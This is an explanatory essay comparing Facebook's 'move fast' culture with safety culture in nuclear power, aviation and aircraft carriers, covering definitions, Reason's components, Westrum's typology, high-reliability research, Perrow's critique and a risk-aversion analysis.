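# Move-fast culture and safety culture in high-risk technology organisations: how they differ and how the difference is measured

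## Where did the ideas of "safety culture" and "move fast" come from?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determines how much attention an organisation gives to hazards when safety competes with other goals, such as output, cost or a launch date. An international panel of experts introduced the term in the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In a move-fast culture, people release a product early, learn from its failures in use and then fix them. Its best-known slogan, "move fast and break things", comes from Facebook.

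The idea of safety culture took shape in the nuclear industry, where experts wanted plant staff to do more than follow written procedures mechanically. "Move fast" took shape at Facebook, where programmers wanted to find out what users liked without spending a year guessing. Both ideas apply in organisations that develop technology quickly and also handle serious hazards.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

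After a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a meeting to review the accident. Its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary report of that meeting. In a 1988 report on basic safety principles, INSAG made safety culture a fundamental management principle and described it as the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects a plant's safety.

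The term "safety culture" caught on before it had an agreed definition. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the INSAG report that specialists cite as INSAG-4, the director general admitted that readers could still interpret the term differently and had little guidance on assessing it. INSAG therefore defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their ...".

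In INSAG's definition, "characteristics and attitudes" covers both the structure of an organisation and the state of mind of its staff. The structure includes a published safety policy, clear lines of authority, enough money and people, and an internal unit that checks safety practices and reports to senior managers. "Overriding" means that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict. INSAG added that managers should not base rewards on output alone. "Warranted by their significance" means that more important safety issues should get more attention, so a faulty emergency pump deserves more than a loose handrail.

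Most of INSAG-4 is about what people do within that structure. INSAG held that good procedures are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what to do if a fault occurs. Managers should treat errors mainly as something to learn from and encourage staff to report their own. They should still discipline gross negligence or repeated failings, but never in a way that teaches staff to hide mistakes.

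INSAG's members expected everyone in nuclear safety to say "But this is what we do already", so they added questions that an organisation could use to examine itself. One question was whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available.

The 1991 definition describes only success, which is a weakness when comparing organisations. Taken literally, it means that a plant where hazards get too little attention has no safety culture at all, even though its staff share habits for dealing with hazards. It also does not specify who judges how much attention a hazard warrants, which is often disputed before an accident.

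A definition from the ACSNI Human Factors Study Group, which advised the UK's Health and Safety Commission, avoids the first of these problems. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) reprints it beside INSAG's. Under the group's definition, safety culture is the product of individual and group "values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of ...", which determine how committed an organisation is to its health and safety programmes and the style and skill with which it runs them. On this wording, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. The group separately described a positive safety culture as one in which people trust each other enough to communicate, share a view of how important safety is, and have confidence that preventive measures work.

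The British definition is also wider in that it names competence and behaviour explicitly and covers health and safety at work in general, whereas INSAG wrote only about nuclear plants. But it omits INSAG's ranking of goals, so an organisation could score well on trust and competence and still have no rule for what to do when a safety check threatens a deadline. INSAG's ranking matters a great deal for a comparison with move-fast culture, because speed is one of the goals that compete with safety.

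RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several more definitions and concludes that no universal one exists. The Confederation of British Industry's 1990 definition, for example, is "the way we do things around here". The IAEA later broadened INSAG's wording. The 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to "protection and safety" instead of nuclear plant safety.

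The idea had spread beyond the nuclear industry well before then. In the foreword to another INSAG report, IAEA (2002), the agency's director general Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that safety culture had been vital to safety discussions in many industries over the previous decade. He explained its appeal by saying that organisations need to win their workforce's commitment to safety as well as have engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

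### Three levels of culture, and the difference from climate

Defining culture as "the way we do things around here" is memorable but of little use to an investigator, because it covers only what people visibly do. The 2002 IAEA guidance instead uses a model by Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as buildings, rituals and behaviour. Espoused values are what people say they support. Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that people in the group hardly notice holding them.

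The guidance illustrates each level, and several of its examples could describe a single workplace. A plant might have a safety policy on the wall and a yearly safety awards ceremony. Its managers might say that errors are opportunities to learn and that nobody gets blamed, but almost everyone there might still assume that carelessness causes accidents. A technician who opened the wrong valve and closed it in time would then have good reason to keep quiet, since reporting the slip would mark her as careless. An inspector who read the policy and interviewed the managers would find nothing wrong.

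With Schein's model, the inspector can go further by looking for places where visible practices contradict stated values. If managers call safety a priority but workers take risks to meet production targets, an unstated assumption is probably guiding the workers, perhaps that the targets matter more. Such assumptions are hard to find and harder to change. People become anxious when they have to re-examine them, and they tend to reinterpret events to fit what they already think.

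Schein also explained that a group develops its assumptions as it learns to survive and hold together, and then passes them on to newcomers. In a company, they reflect the beliefs of the founders and of the leaders who made it successful. A habit that once brought success can therefore outlast the conditions in which it made sense. The IAEA similarly said that strong cultures may perform very well for a time and become "highly inappropriate" when the environment changes.

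Climate is narrower than culture. The guidance defines it as the atmosphere in an organisation at a given moment, as its members perceive and react to it. Safety climate means employees' shared perceptions, at a given moment, of how much their organisation values safety, and researchers usually measure it by survey. People are more aware of climate than of culture, and it changes sooner. If the plant's director halted production for a week to replace a worn part, a survey the following month might well show a better safety climate, while the assumption about careless workers remained unchanged. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) includes stability in its concept of culture. The attitudes must be widely held, and they change by evolution more than by revolution.

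### Facebook's motto

Facebook's assumptions, too, came from its founder and its early success. According to *Facebookers are now 'Metamates'* (Barrett, 2022), Zuckerberg first wrote down the company's values in 2007. *As Mark Zuckerberg Turns 30, His 10 Best Quotes as CEO* (Fell) dates an early form of the motto, "Move fast and break things", to October 2009. It came with a warning that anyone who was not breaking stuff was going too slowly. Fortune (2012) reported that by May 2012, posters all over the company's campus carried the words, along with "Done is better than perfect".

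The fullest early statement of the "move fast" idea is Zuckerberg's letter to investors in Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Zuckerberg called the company's method "the Hacker Way" and defined hacking as building something quickly or testing the limits of what is possible. Programmers released small changes and learned from them, while other companies tried to get everything right at once. They settled disagreements by building a prototype, and a saying in the office was "Code wins arguments". A testing system could try out thousands of versions of Facebook at once.

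Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that most growing companies slow down too much because they come to fear mistakes more than missing opportunities. The motto was meant to counter that fear: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Eric Ries, a writer on start-up methods, quoted the letter with approval on the day of the filing, and in Startup Lessons Learned's *The Hacker Way* (2012) called it a manifesto for a new way of doing business.

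The slogan does not make clear exactly what Facebook was willing to break. In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, Andrew Bosworth, later the company's chief technology officer, interprets "break things" broadly, as a readiness to give up a good product in search of a great one. He compares Facebook to a hiker who has climbed one hill, sees higher mountains beyond and must first go down into the valley. When Facebook opened a network for college students to everyone, it risked losing the students. Zuckerberg's own explanations are plainer and concern software faults. They probably better reflect how programmers understood the motto from day to day, since Bosworth was writing after the company had retired it and says that people often misunderstood it.

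On 30 April 2014, at Facebook's conference for outside developers, Zuckerberg replaced the motto "move fast and break things" with "move fast with stable infra" ("infra" is short for infrastructure). According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he said the company had tolerated a few bugs in order to move quickly, but fixing them was now taking more time than moving quickly had saved.

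With this change, Facebook promised to support its core programming interfaces, which other companies' apps use to connect to it, for at least two years after altering them. It also promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours. It would keep experimenting with new features but label them as trial versions. In effect, the company became more cautious with the parts on which others had built their businesses while remaining free to experiment with the rest.

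Speed remained the goal, and Zuckerberg had changed only how to reach it, so this was not a conversion to safety culture. In an interview with Masters of Scale (2018), a podcast on building companies, he said that moving fast always means giving something up. Facebook at first accepted bugs in exchange for speed, and later it invested heavily in infrastructure so that it could keep moving fast. Barrett reported that "Move Fast" was first on the list when the company, by then called Meta, revised its values in 2022, although staff were now expected to move fast together and in one direction.

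### Why the motto suited a website

In the same Masters of Scale interview, Zuckerberg qualified this strategy, saying it works for internet software "that you can change every day". Any engineer could try an idea on perhaps 10,000 or 50,000 people, with some rules for sensitive matters, and see how it affected sharing, friendships, revenue and running costs. If the idea failed, the engineer recorded the lesson and the main site stayed as it was. Facebook had 1.28 billion users in 2014, so a test on 50,000 would have reached about one in 25,000.

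Under these conditions, each failure did little harm, so the company could tolerate many of them. Failures also showed up quickly in the measurements, so engineers could connect each one with the change that had caused it. They could then undo the change, which kept a bad guess from doing lasting damage to the product. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the podcast about a summer intern who set off a bug on purpose to learn how the site could recover, and took Facebook down for 30 minutes. The company hired him, named this kind of test after him and added protections so that it would not bring down the site again.

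Reid Hoffman, the podcast's host and a co-founder of LinkedIn, saw that the approach does not work everywhere. He contrasted the "world of bits", which is easy to rework, with the more expensive "world of atoms", and told entrepreneurs to distinguish fixable problems from fatal ones. In his mild example from the world of atoms, Kara Goldin's drinks company sold flavoured water without preservatives while she was still looking for a way to stop it spoiling, and her staff checked the bottles for mould.

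Zuckerberg said that many of his daily decisions came down to whether a test would destroy the company. If it would not, and the cost was modest, he generally let the team go ahead. This rule is sound when the company suffers most of the harm from its own mistakes. It does not cover harm to other people that the company would survive, which is the kind INSAG had in mind when it put safety above production.

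Even a website can do damage of this kind. At the 2014 conference Zuckerberg also announced that apps could no longer collect what a user's friends had shared with that user. Until then, an app could receive data about people who had never chosen to use it. Engineers can change such a rule in an afternoon, but they cannot recall the copies that outsiders have already made. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents that, as Barrett reported, showed the company ignoring findings that its apps harmed teenage girls' mental health. Zuckerberg dismissed the leak as an effort to paint a false picture. Harm to mental health may take years to appear, and a short test could easily miss it.

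A reactor accident is expensive and can't be undone with a software update, and the faults that lead to one can lie hidden for years. Nuclear operators value learning from mistakes as much as Facebook did, but they cannot expose the public to mistakes and measure the results. They have to learn from smaller errors, and INSAG praised plants whose staff reported even those with no apparent consequences. Such reports depend on people like the technician with the valve. High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. Researchers have since studied how these organisations keep staff reporting such errors.

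Some companies with Silicon Valley habits now make cars, aircraft and advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing AI systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. David Robinson, who used to work there, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the AI industry must copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. When failures are damaging, slow to appear and irreversible, how can an organisation learn enough before the first serious one, and how much must it slow down to do so?

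## What does an organisation with a strong safety culture do differently?

Serious accidents are too rare for an organisation to learn much from them. The psychologist James Reason noted in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed near one per million departures for 25 years. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident a decade, and several years without one would not show whether it was careful or lucky. Like INSAG, Reason therefore wanted organisations to learn from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations with a strong safety culture differ from others in large part in how people pass on that kind of information and what others do with it.

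### Reason's four components

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) divided safety culture into a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture. Together they produce what he called an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current weaknesses.

In a reporting culture, people tell the organisation about their errors and near misses. They have good reasons not to, since a report takes time, managers may ignore it, and the reporter may get into trouble. US aviation addressed the fear of trouble by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Pilots send their reports to NASA, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Under the terms that Reason quoted, a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days avoided a fine or a suspended licence. This applied only if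 the event was not a crime or an accident and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. NASA's staff removed the names and destroyed the original reports. They received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in the whole of 1995.

A promise not to punish people who report honest mistakes works only if staff believe it, so reporting depends on a just culture, in which the organisation still disciplines reckless acts. James Reason rejected a complete amnesty because workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and they lose faith in managers who tolerate this.

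To show which unsafe acts deserve blame, Reason used three cases from David Marx, an aircraft engineer who also trained in law. In each, a technician inspecting an aircraft at night misses a crack. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, and is unlucky. The second tries to save effort by walking underneath with a hand-held torch, two metres from the rivets. The third also uses a torch, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights and the aircraft is about to leave. Reason blamed the technician who was saving effort, but held the company mainly responsible for the crack missed by the one who lacked equipment, although both had broken the same rule.

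A manager who punished people according to the outcome would treat all three alike. Reason preferred the "substitution test" of Neil Johnston, an airline training captain. Managers ask whether someone else with similar qualifications and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual only hides a fault in the system. Reason guessed that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless by this test.

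Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Reason defined a learning culture as the competence to draw the right conclusions from safety information and the will to make major changes when they are needed. A learning culture also supports reporting, because people stop filing reports when nothing comes of them. Safety reports at British Airways more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. Between early 1993 and early 1995, the number that the airline classed as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds. These results are encouraging, but the airline graded its own reports and Reason gave no comparison with other airlines.

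He also described less favourable evidence from Sweden. Workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme there, but accidents did not fall significantly. After researchers trained workers to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though no less frequent. Those studies mainly concerned everyday injuries to individuals, so they provide little evidence about disasters, but they do suggest that collecting reports is not enough by itself.

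In a flexible culture, authority moves during an emergency from senior managers to the people on the spot who understand the problem best, and moves back afterwards. This works only if managers respect those people's skills, which requires a lot of training. A flexible culture also needs the other components of a safety culture, since an expert who expects punishment for a wrong decision will wait for orders.

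Reason thought managers could build a safety culture deliberately, by changing practices first and letting beliefs follow. The sociologist Susan Silbey has described a strong objection among sociologists, who hold that culture emerges from people's interactions and cannot serve as a tool for preventing accidents. She also found that work on safety culture often reduces it to the attitudes of the lowest-ranking workers, who have the least power. Reason's programme partly avoids this second criticism because it requires managers to change their own rules on punishment. But whether staff trust an amnesty depends on how managers treat the next person who admits a mistake. The aviation experts Reason cited warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports.

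### What happens to the bearer of bad news

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He traced the differences to what leaders care about: mainly their own power in pathological organisations, rules and departmental territory in bureaucratic ones, and the organisation's mission in generative ones. His best-known test is how an organisation treats people who bring bad news. In the version reproduced in Geraghty's *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, pathological organisations "shoot" these messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them.

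If the technician who opened the wrong valve and closed it in time reports her mistake in a pathological organisation, her manager blames her and her colleagues learn to keep quiet. In a bureaucratic organisation, she fills in a form, which goes to the correct office. Nobody treats her badly, but nobody tells the plant next door, where the valves have the same confusing labels. In a generative organisation, her manager asks how the mistake happened, has someone check similar valves elsewhere and uses the case to teach others what to report.

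The Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl came close to the pathological type. Reason quoted the Soviet nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years nuclear power stations did not notify each other of accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI developers from past disasters, describes a milder case at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, and a run on deposits destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues also recalled that Facebook's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News".

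Real organisations rarely fit a single type exactly, and a hospital or an airline can contain all three in different departments. Westrum supported his scheme mostly with case studies, but it has spread well beyond hazardous industries. Software researchers also use it, as in DORA's *generative organizational culture*.

### The ten traits of the US nuclear industry

Reason and Westrum described safety culture as outsiders, while the US nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have tried to write down what they expect from a plant. The NRC published nine traits of a positive safety culture in 2011. According to its *Safety Culture Common Language*, a panel of regulators and industry representatives then met in public workshops to agree on common terms, added decision-making as a tenth trait, and divided the ten into 40 more specific attributes. *Traits of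 a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), published by INPO, the industry's standards body, groups them as follows.

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Commitment by individuals | A questioning attitude; personal accountability; communication about safety |
| Commitment by managers | Decision-making; accountability of leaders; a respectful place to work |
| Systems for running the plant | An environment for raising concerns; continuous learning; planning and control of work; finding and fixing problems |

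A questioning attitude means that people look for signs that something is wrong even when they expect success. In the NRC's examples, workers who get an unexpected test result should investigate it thoroughly before the activity continues, rather than assume that the instrument is faulty. If a procedure is unclear or they cannot carry it out as written, they should stop work until someone has resolved the problem. They should also check the site again, even if past work has gone well.

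The trait called an environment for raising concerns grew out of retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone nuclear plant. In response, the NRC told plant operators in 1996 that employees must feel free to raise safety concerns. The current guidance also calls for a second route for complaints, outside line managers' control, so that an engineer can bypass a boss who is the source of the problem. Managers should investigate every claim of retaliation and deal with any "chilling effect" on other staff.

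In an organisation with a strong safety culture, people who want to proceed with an action must show that it is safe, rather than leaving objectors to show that it is unsafe. The NRC's guidance for inspectors already included this rule before the workshops. The guidance also requires cautious assumptions, and reviews after important decisions to check whether those assumptions were right.

This rule about who must prove what is more useful than much of the rest because it changes the decision when the evidence is incomplete. Almost any company could claim to value respect, learning and communication, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. INPO justified the traits by saying that experience had shown them to be present in positive safety cultures. The list reflects the considered beliefs of practitioners who discussed it in workshops, but the workshops did not test which traits prevent accidents.

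### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage serious hazards unusually well. The group called these high-reliability organisations. Its early cases were air traffic control, the electricity grid of a Californian utility and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

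For their carrier study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent long periods on board watching operations and interviewing the crew. They followed two ships, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, under four captains in all, through training and across the Pacific. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier.

The aircraft carriers were reliable even though their crews were young, almost everyone left within about 40 months, and half the officers changed each year. Aircraft took off and landed on a crowded deck among fuel and bombs. The researchers came to think the constant turnover helped, because everyone was always teaching or learning and few people had time to become complacent. Turnover also spread useful lessons from ship to ship, often as stories.

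Researchers studying an aircraft carrier found that planning and deck work were closer to negotiation than to the strict military hierarchy they had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers did not penalise a sailor who turned out to be wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

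The crew also checked each other constantly. A landing jet catches a cable, and the crew must set four separate engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship might listen to the settings on the communication channels, ready to react to anything unusual. When Enterprise recorded its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, the crews had made about a million settings, and there was no record of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. Experienced crew estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years.

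When the pace rose, expertise counted for more than rank. Reason, drawing on the Berkeley group's work, described an aircraft carrier with about 70 of its 90 aircraft in the air, where senior enlisted sailors would advise commanders and "gently direct lieutenants". In air traffic control, a sudden change of wind could force controllers to reroute aircraft around three major airports and several smaller fields and bases. Controllers gathered around the busiest radar screens to offer advice, and the most experienced led the decisions, even when supervisors were present. The usual hierarchy returned once the rush ended.

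The group also studied a Californian nuclear plant. Reason noted that many of its operators and supervisors had served in the nuclear Navy, and thought this military background mattered. People who have learned the same procedures and priorities can act separately and still make compatible decisions. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued more generally that an organisation must first give its members shared assumptions, and can then safely let them act on their own.

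These organisations restricted learning by trial and error, which Facebook encouraged. Carrier crews used it for matters such as how best to park aircraft on a new deck. But where an error could quickly grow into a disaster, managers discouraged trial and error and investigated even small slips at once. Weick suggested that simulation, imagination and stories about other people's mistakes could replace trial and error.

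Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The table lists each one with an example from the carriers or the nuclear guidance.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as signs of larger trouble | Carrier crews investigate minor slips immediately |
| Reluctance to simplify | Do not settle for the most convenient explanation | Nuclear workers do not assume that an odd reading comes from a faulty instrument |
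| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening now | A dozen people listen to the cable settings |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain errors and recover from them | Officers know several jobs besides their own |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most about the problem lead | Enlisted specialists guide higher-ranking officers |

Carrier crews sometimes had to rush too. When the Navy cut one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw greater risks to people and equipment. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that was slow to admit it was not ready. Enterprise ran aground off San Diego, and the researchers suspected that an overambitious exercise was partly to blame.

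### An unexplained test result on the eve of a launch

Suppose a carmaker plans to send new braking software to 100,000 cars tomorrow. An engineer finds that the brakes responded half a second late in one of 400 test stops. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in that time. She does not know whether the software, the car or the test equipment caused the delay.

In a move-fast organisation, she might run the test ten more times, and everyone would relax when the car passed each time. The extra tests show very little, because if the fault is real and affects one stop in 400, all ten reruns will pass about 98 per cent of the time. She would need about 1,200 stops to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault again.

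She tells her manager anyway. The manager, who is responsible for the launch date, asks whether she can reproduce the problem or show that the software caused it. She can do neither by morning. Nobody has threatened her, but she now has to prove that the update is dangerous, and the launch goes ahead because she can't.

The manager suggests a compromise that works well for websites. The company would send the update to only 1,000 cars, watch the data and withdraw the update if late stops appear. If each car brakes 50 times a day and the fault is as common as in the test, those cars would brake late about 125 times on the first day. The company would discover the fault quickly, but possibly through a crash, and withdrawing the update would not help anyone already hurt.

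If the result was only a quirk of the test equipment, this decision will look sensible, since the update arrived on time and nobody was hurt. The next odd result will then be easier to dismiss. Safety researchers use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it so far.

In an organisation with a strong safety culture, the same engineer stops the release as soon as she finds the late response. Like the sailor on the flight deck, she doesn't need permission. Her manager thanks her and brings in the people who know the brake controller and the test equipment best, whatever their rank. They keep the original data, inspect the sensors and look for similar results in older tests. One named person remains responsible for the final decision. If that person overrules the engineer, she can take the matter to someone outside her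 chain of command.

The manager now has to show that the update is safe. The team might find a loose connector in the test equipment, reproduce the half-second delay with it, and repair it. The company then launches two days late with a good explanation. If the team finds nothing in two days, the company either postpones the update or releases it without the part that controls braking. In either case, nobody punishes the engineer for holding up the update, and the other test teams hear what happened.

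Both organisations had the same test result and equally capable engineers. They reached different decisions because they had different rules for what to do when evidence is incomplete. The safer rule delays work whenever an alarm turns out to be false, and most alarms may be false.

Kroll and colleagues pointed out that permission to raise a concern is not enough to prevent an accident. The organisation needs to agree in advance that certain concerns will settle the decision, or managers will argue about each one under deadline pressure. In this case, the carmaker could have made a rule months earlier against releasing braking software with an unexplained test result.

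### Do complex systems fail whatever the culture?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could prevent all serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he developed from his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will eventually have them because of how they are built. These systems are complex, meaning that small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly triggers the next, with little chance to pause. Adding safety devices may make things worse by creating more parts that can interact.

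Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. People on the spot need to think for themselves when faults combine unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control because a local improvisation could cause trouble elsewhere. He did not believe one organisation could do both. He favoured giving up technologies with catastrophic potential, such as nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

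The political scientist Scott Sagan took up the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and close calls with US nuclear weapons. He found a worrying number of dangerous incidents, even though the system had money, discipline and many layers of backup. He argued that backups can themselves cause failures or make people overconfident. He also doubted how well organisations learn from close calls, since people and units that fear blame have good reason to hide them or describe them as successes, and the official record may then look better than the operation is.

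The carrier studies show that crews can combine central discipline with local judgement, which Perrow considered contradictory demands, at least when they have military training and practise together constantly. The crews did this by switching between the two and by training everyone to share the same assumptions.

Reason accepted more of Perrow's argument. He agreed that nobody can understand a complex system completely, and that some weaknesses will escape notice even in an excellent culture. He thought the important difference between organisations was what they did about the weaknesses they already knew about. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the dealings of its Singapore office. The group treasurer later admitted that they should have made it their highest priority, but "there was always something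 else more pressing". Better attention to this known problem might well have prevented the collapse. Kroll and colleagues similarly argued that before many famous disasters, people knew of the hazards and failed to act.

Perrow's claim that accidents in these systems are inevitable in the long run is compatible with the Berkeley group's claim that good organisation can make them much rarer. Making an accident ten times rarer is a great achievement if it would kill a few people, but Perrow's advice to avoid the technology altogether is harder to dismiss if an accident could destroy a city. Sagan's objection about concealed close calls is a bigger problem for supporters of safety culture, because it casts doubt on the reports that Reason's whole scheme relies on. A just culture is meant to remove the motive for concealment, but it is hardest to maintain when careers or military budgets are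 at stake.

The field studies themselves also have a weakness, because the Berkeley group chose its cases for their apparent success. Rochlin and colleagues did not compare their carriers with similar ships that had poor records, and acknowledged that their comparisons with other organisations were far from complete. Constant cross-checking and respect for expertise may explain the carriers' record, but unsafe organisations might have had the same habits. Money, careful staff selection or luck could also have contributed.

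According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original research covered units within larger organisations, and those units did not necessarily resemble the rest. A carrier's flight deck can run very well while crew elsewhere on the ship make mistakes, as the grounding of the Enterprise suggests. Even a good unit can deteriorate quickly. According to a patient-safety newsletter (APSF, 2003), the submarine USS Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, and its crew failed to question their commanding officer although their jobs required it.

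## Is a safety culture just an aversion to risk?

A company can have good reason to be careful even if it does not mind risk. The carmaker that held back its braking software lost two days over one late stop in 400 tests. A colleague with a launch date to meet might blame the delay on a dislike of risk. Zuckerberg made a similar complaint about growing companies in his 2012 letter.

### Caution without risk aversion

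Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with an equal or better average outcome. For example, a risk-averse person would take a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, even though the toss is also worth $50 on average.

Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, u, which gives the value that a person places on each amount of money. For a risk-averse person the function is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as the amount grows, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. In symbols, for any two different amounts x and y and any probability p between 0 and 1,

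u(px + (1 − p)y) > p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

The left side is the utility of getting the gamble's average payout for certain, and the right side is the gamble's average utility. If u is the square root, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the coin toss has an average utility of only 5, the same as a sure $25. This person would swap the toss for any sure sum above $25. A risk-neutral person's utility function is a straight line, so only the average payout matters to them.

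A hypothetical risk-neutral software firm ships 100 changes a year, 2 per cent of them faulty. It could buy a review that halves the number of faults and costs $1,000 a change. In the first case below, each fault costs $10,000 to fix. In the second, each fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion loss.

| | Cheap faults | Faults that may cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one fault | $10,000 | $10 million |
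| Faults prevented in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Average yearly saving | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Yearly cost of the review | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The firm should decline the review in the first case and buy it in the second, where it saves a hundred times its cost, even though the firm's attitude to risk is the same in both. Risk aversion would change the decision only if the average saving were somewhat less than the cost. For example, if each fault had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, the review would save $50,000 a year on average. A risk-neutral firm would then decline it, but a risk-averse firm might still buy it as a kind of insurance.

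INSAG's phrase about giving safety issues the attention "warranted by their significance" fits this calculation well. Its phrase "overriding priority" is harder to reconcile with it, because a firm that put safety first without limit would pay for the review even when a fault would cost little.

Even in the second case, the review may look like a waste of money for years. Without it, the firm has about a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year and about an 82 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. A manager who cancelled the review would probably save the firm $1 million over that decade without having to justify the decision.

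A real firm would also not know that the chance of disaster was 1 in 100. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of several books on the subject, noted that the more serious public arguments about risk involve a great deal of uncertainty. The firm in this example breaks even if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per fault. With two faults a year, it would need 5,000 years to see 10,000 of them, so it cannot tell from its own records whether its chance of disaster is above or below that level.

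An average is also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A firm that goes bankrupt in its third year cannot earn profits over the next 50. If better information may arrive later, even a risk-neutral decision-maker has a reason to postpone an irreversible step, since waiting keeps both options open.

Some losses also fall on outsiders. Suppose the firm is a start-up worth $5 million. A billion-dollar disaster would cost its owners only that $5 million, so each fault costs them $50,000 on average. The $100,000 review is therefore not worth its price to them, although it would save everyone combined $10 million a year. Insurance and liability law can make the owners pay for more of the harm, but only up to the limit of the firm's money and insurance cover.

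### Taking large risks deliberately

Navies that land jets on ships and electricity companies that build reactors are not thoroughly risk-averse. They accept a serious hazard because they want the benefits, and then spend heavily on controlling it.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States regulated five such hazards. They describe how nuclear regulators understood early on that reactors were too complex for anyone to design, build and run without error. The regulators therefore required reactors that could withstand errors and limit their consequences. Designers used wide safety margins, duplicated equipment and added emergency cooling, and early reactors also relied on a containment structure to hold in whatever escaped from the core.

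### Fear of blame, and safety clutter

People who are anxious to avoid risk can also make an organisation less safe if the risks they avoid are their own. The engineer who found the late braking response might have best protected her career by running the test again and ignoring the first result. Her manager might have protected himself with a form recording that somebody else had approved the release. Either action would have reduced a personal risk without fixing the brakes.

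Such forms tend to pile up. In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard applied the idea to the construction industry and reported a growing view that some of these practices may even reduce an organisation's capacity to prevent harm.

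Rae discussed several kinds of clutter in the podcast *What is safety clutter?*. One is duplication, where two activities perform the same function, so at least one is unnecessary. Another is applying a safeguard too generally, such as requiring an office worker to complete a building-site risk assessment before changing a light bulb. A third is specifying a task in too much detail.

Rae's rule about duplication needs some care, because some duplication can catch mistakes. On aircraft carriers, a dozen people listen to the same cable settings, and each can catch a mistake that the others miss. A worker who copies the same answers onto a second form is unlikely to catch anything.

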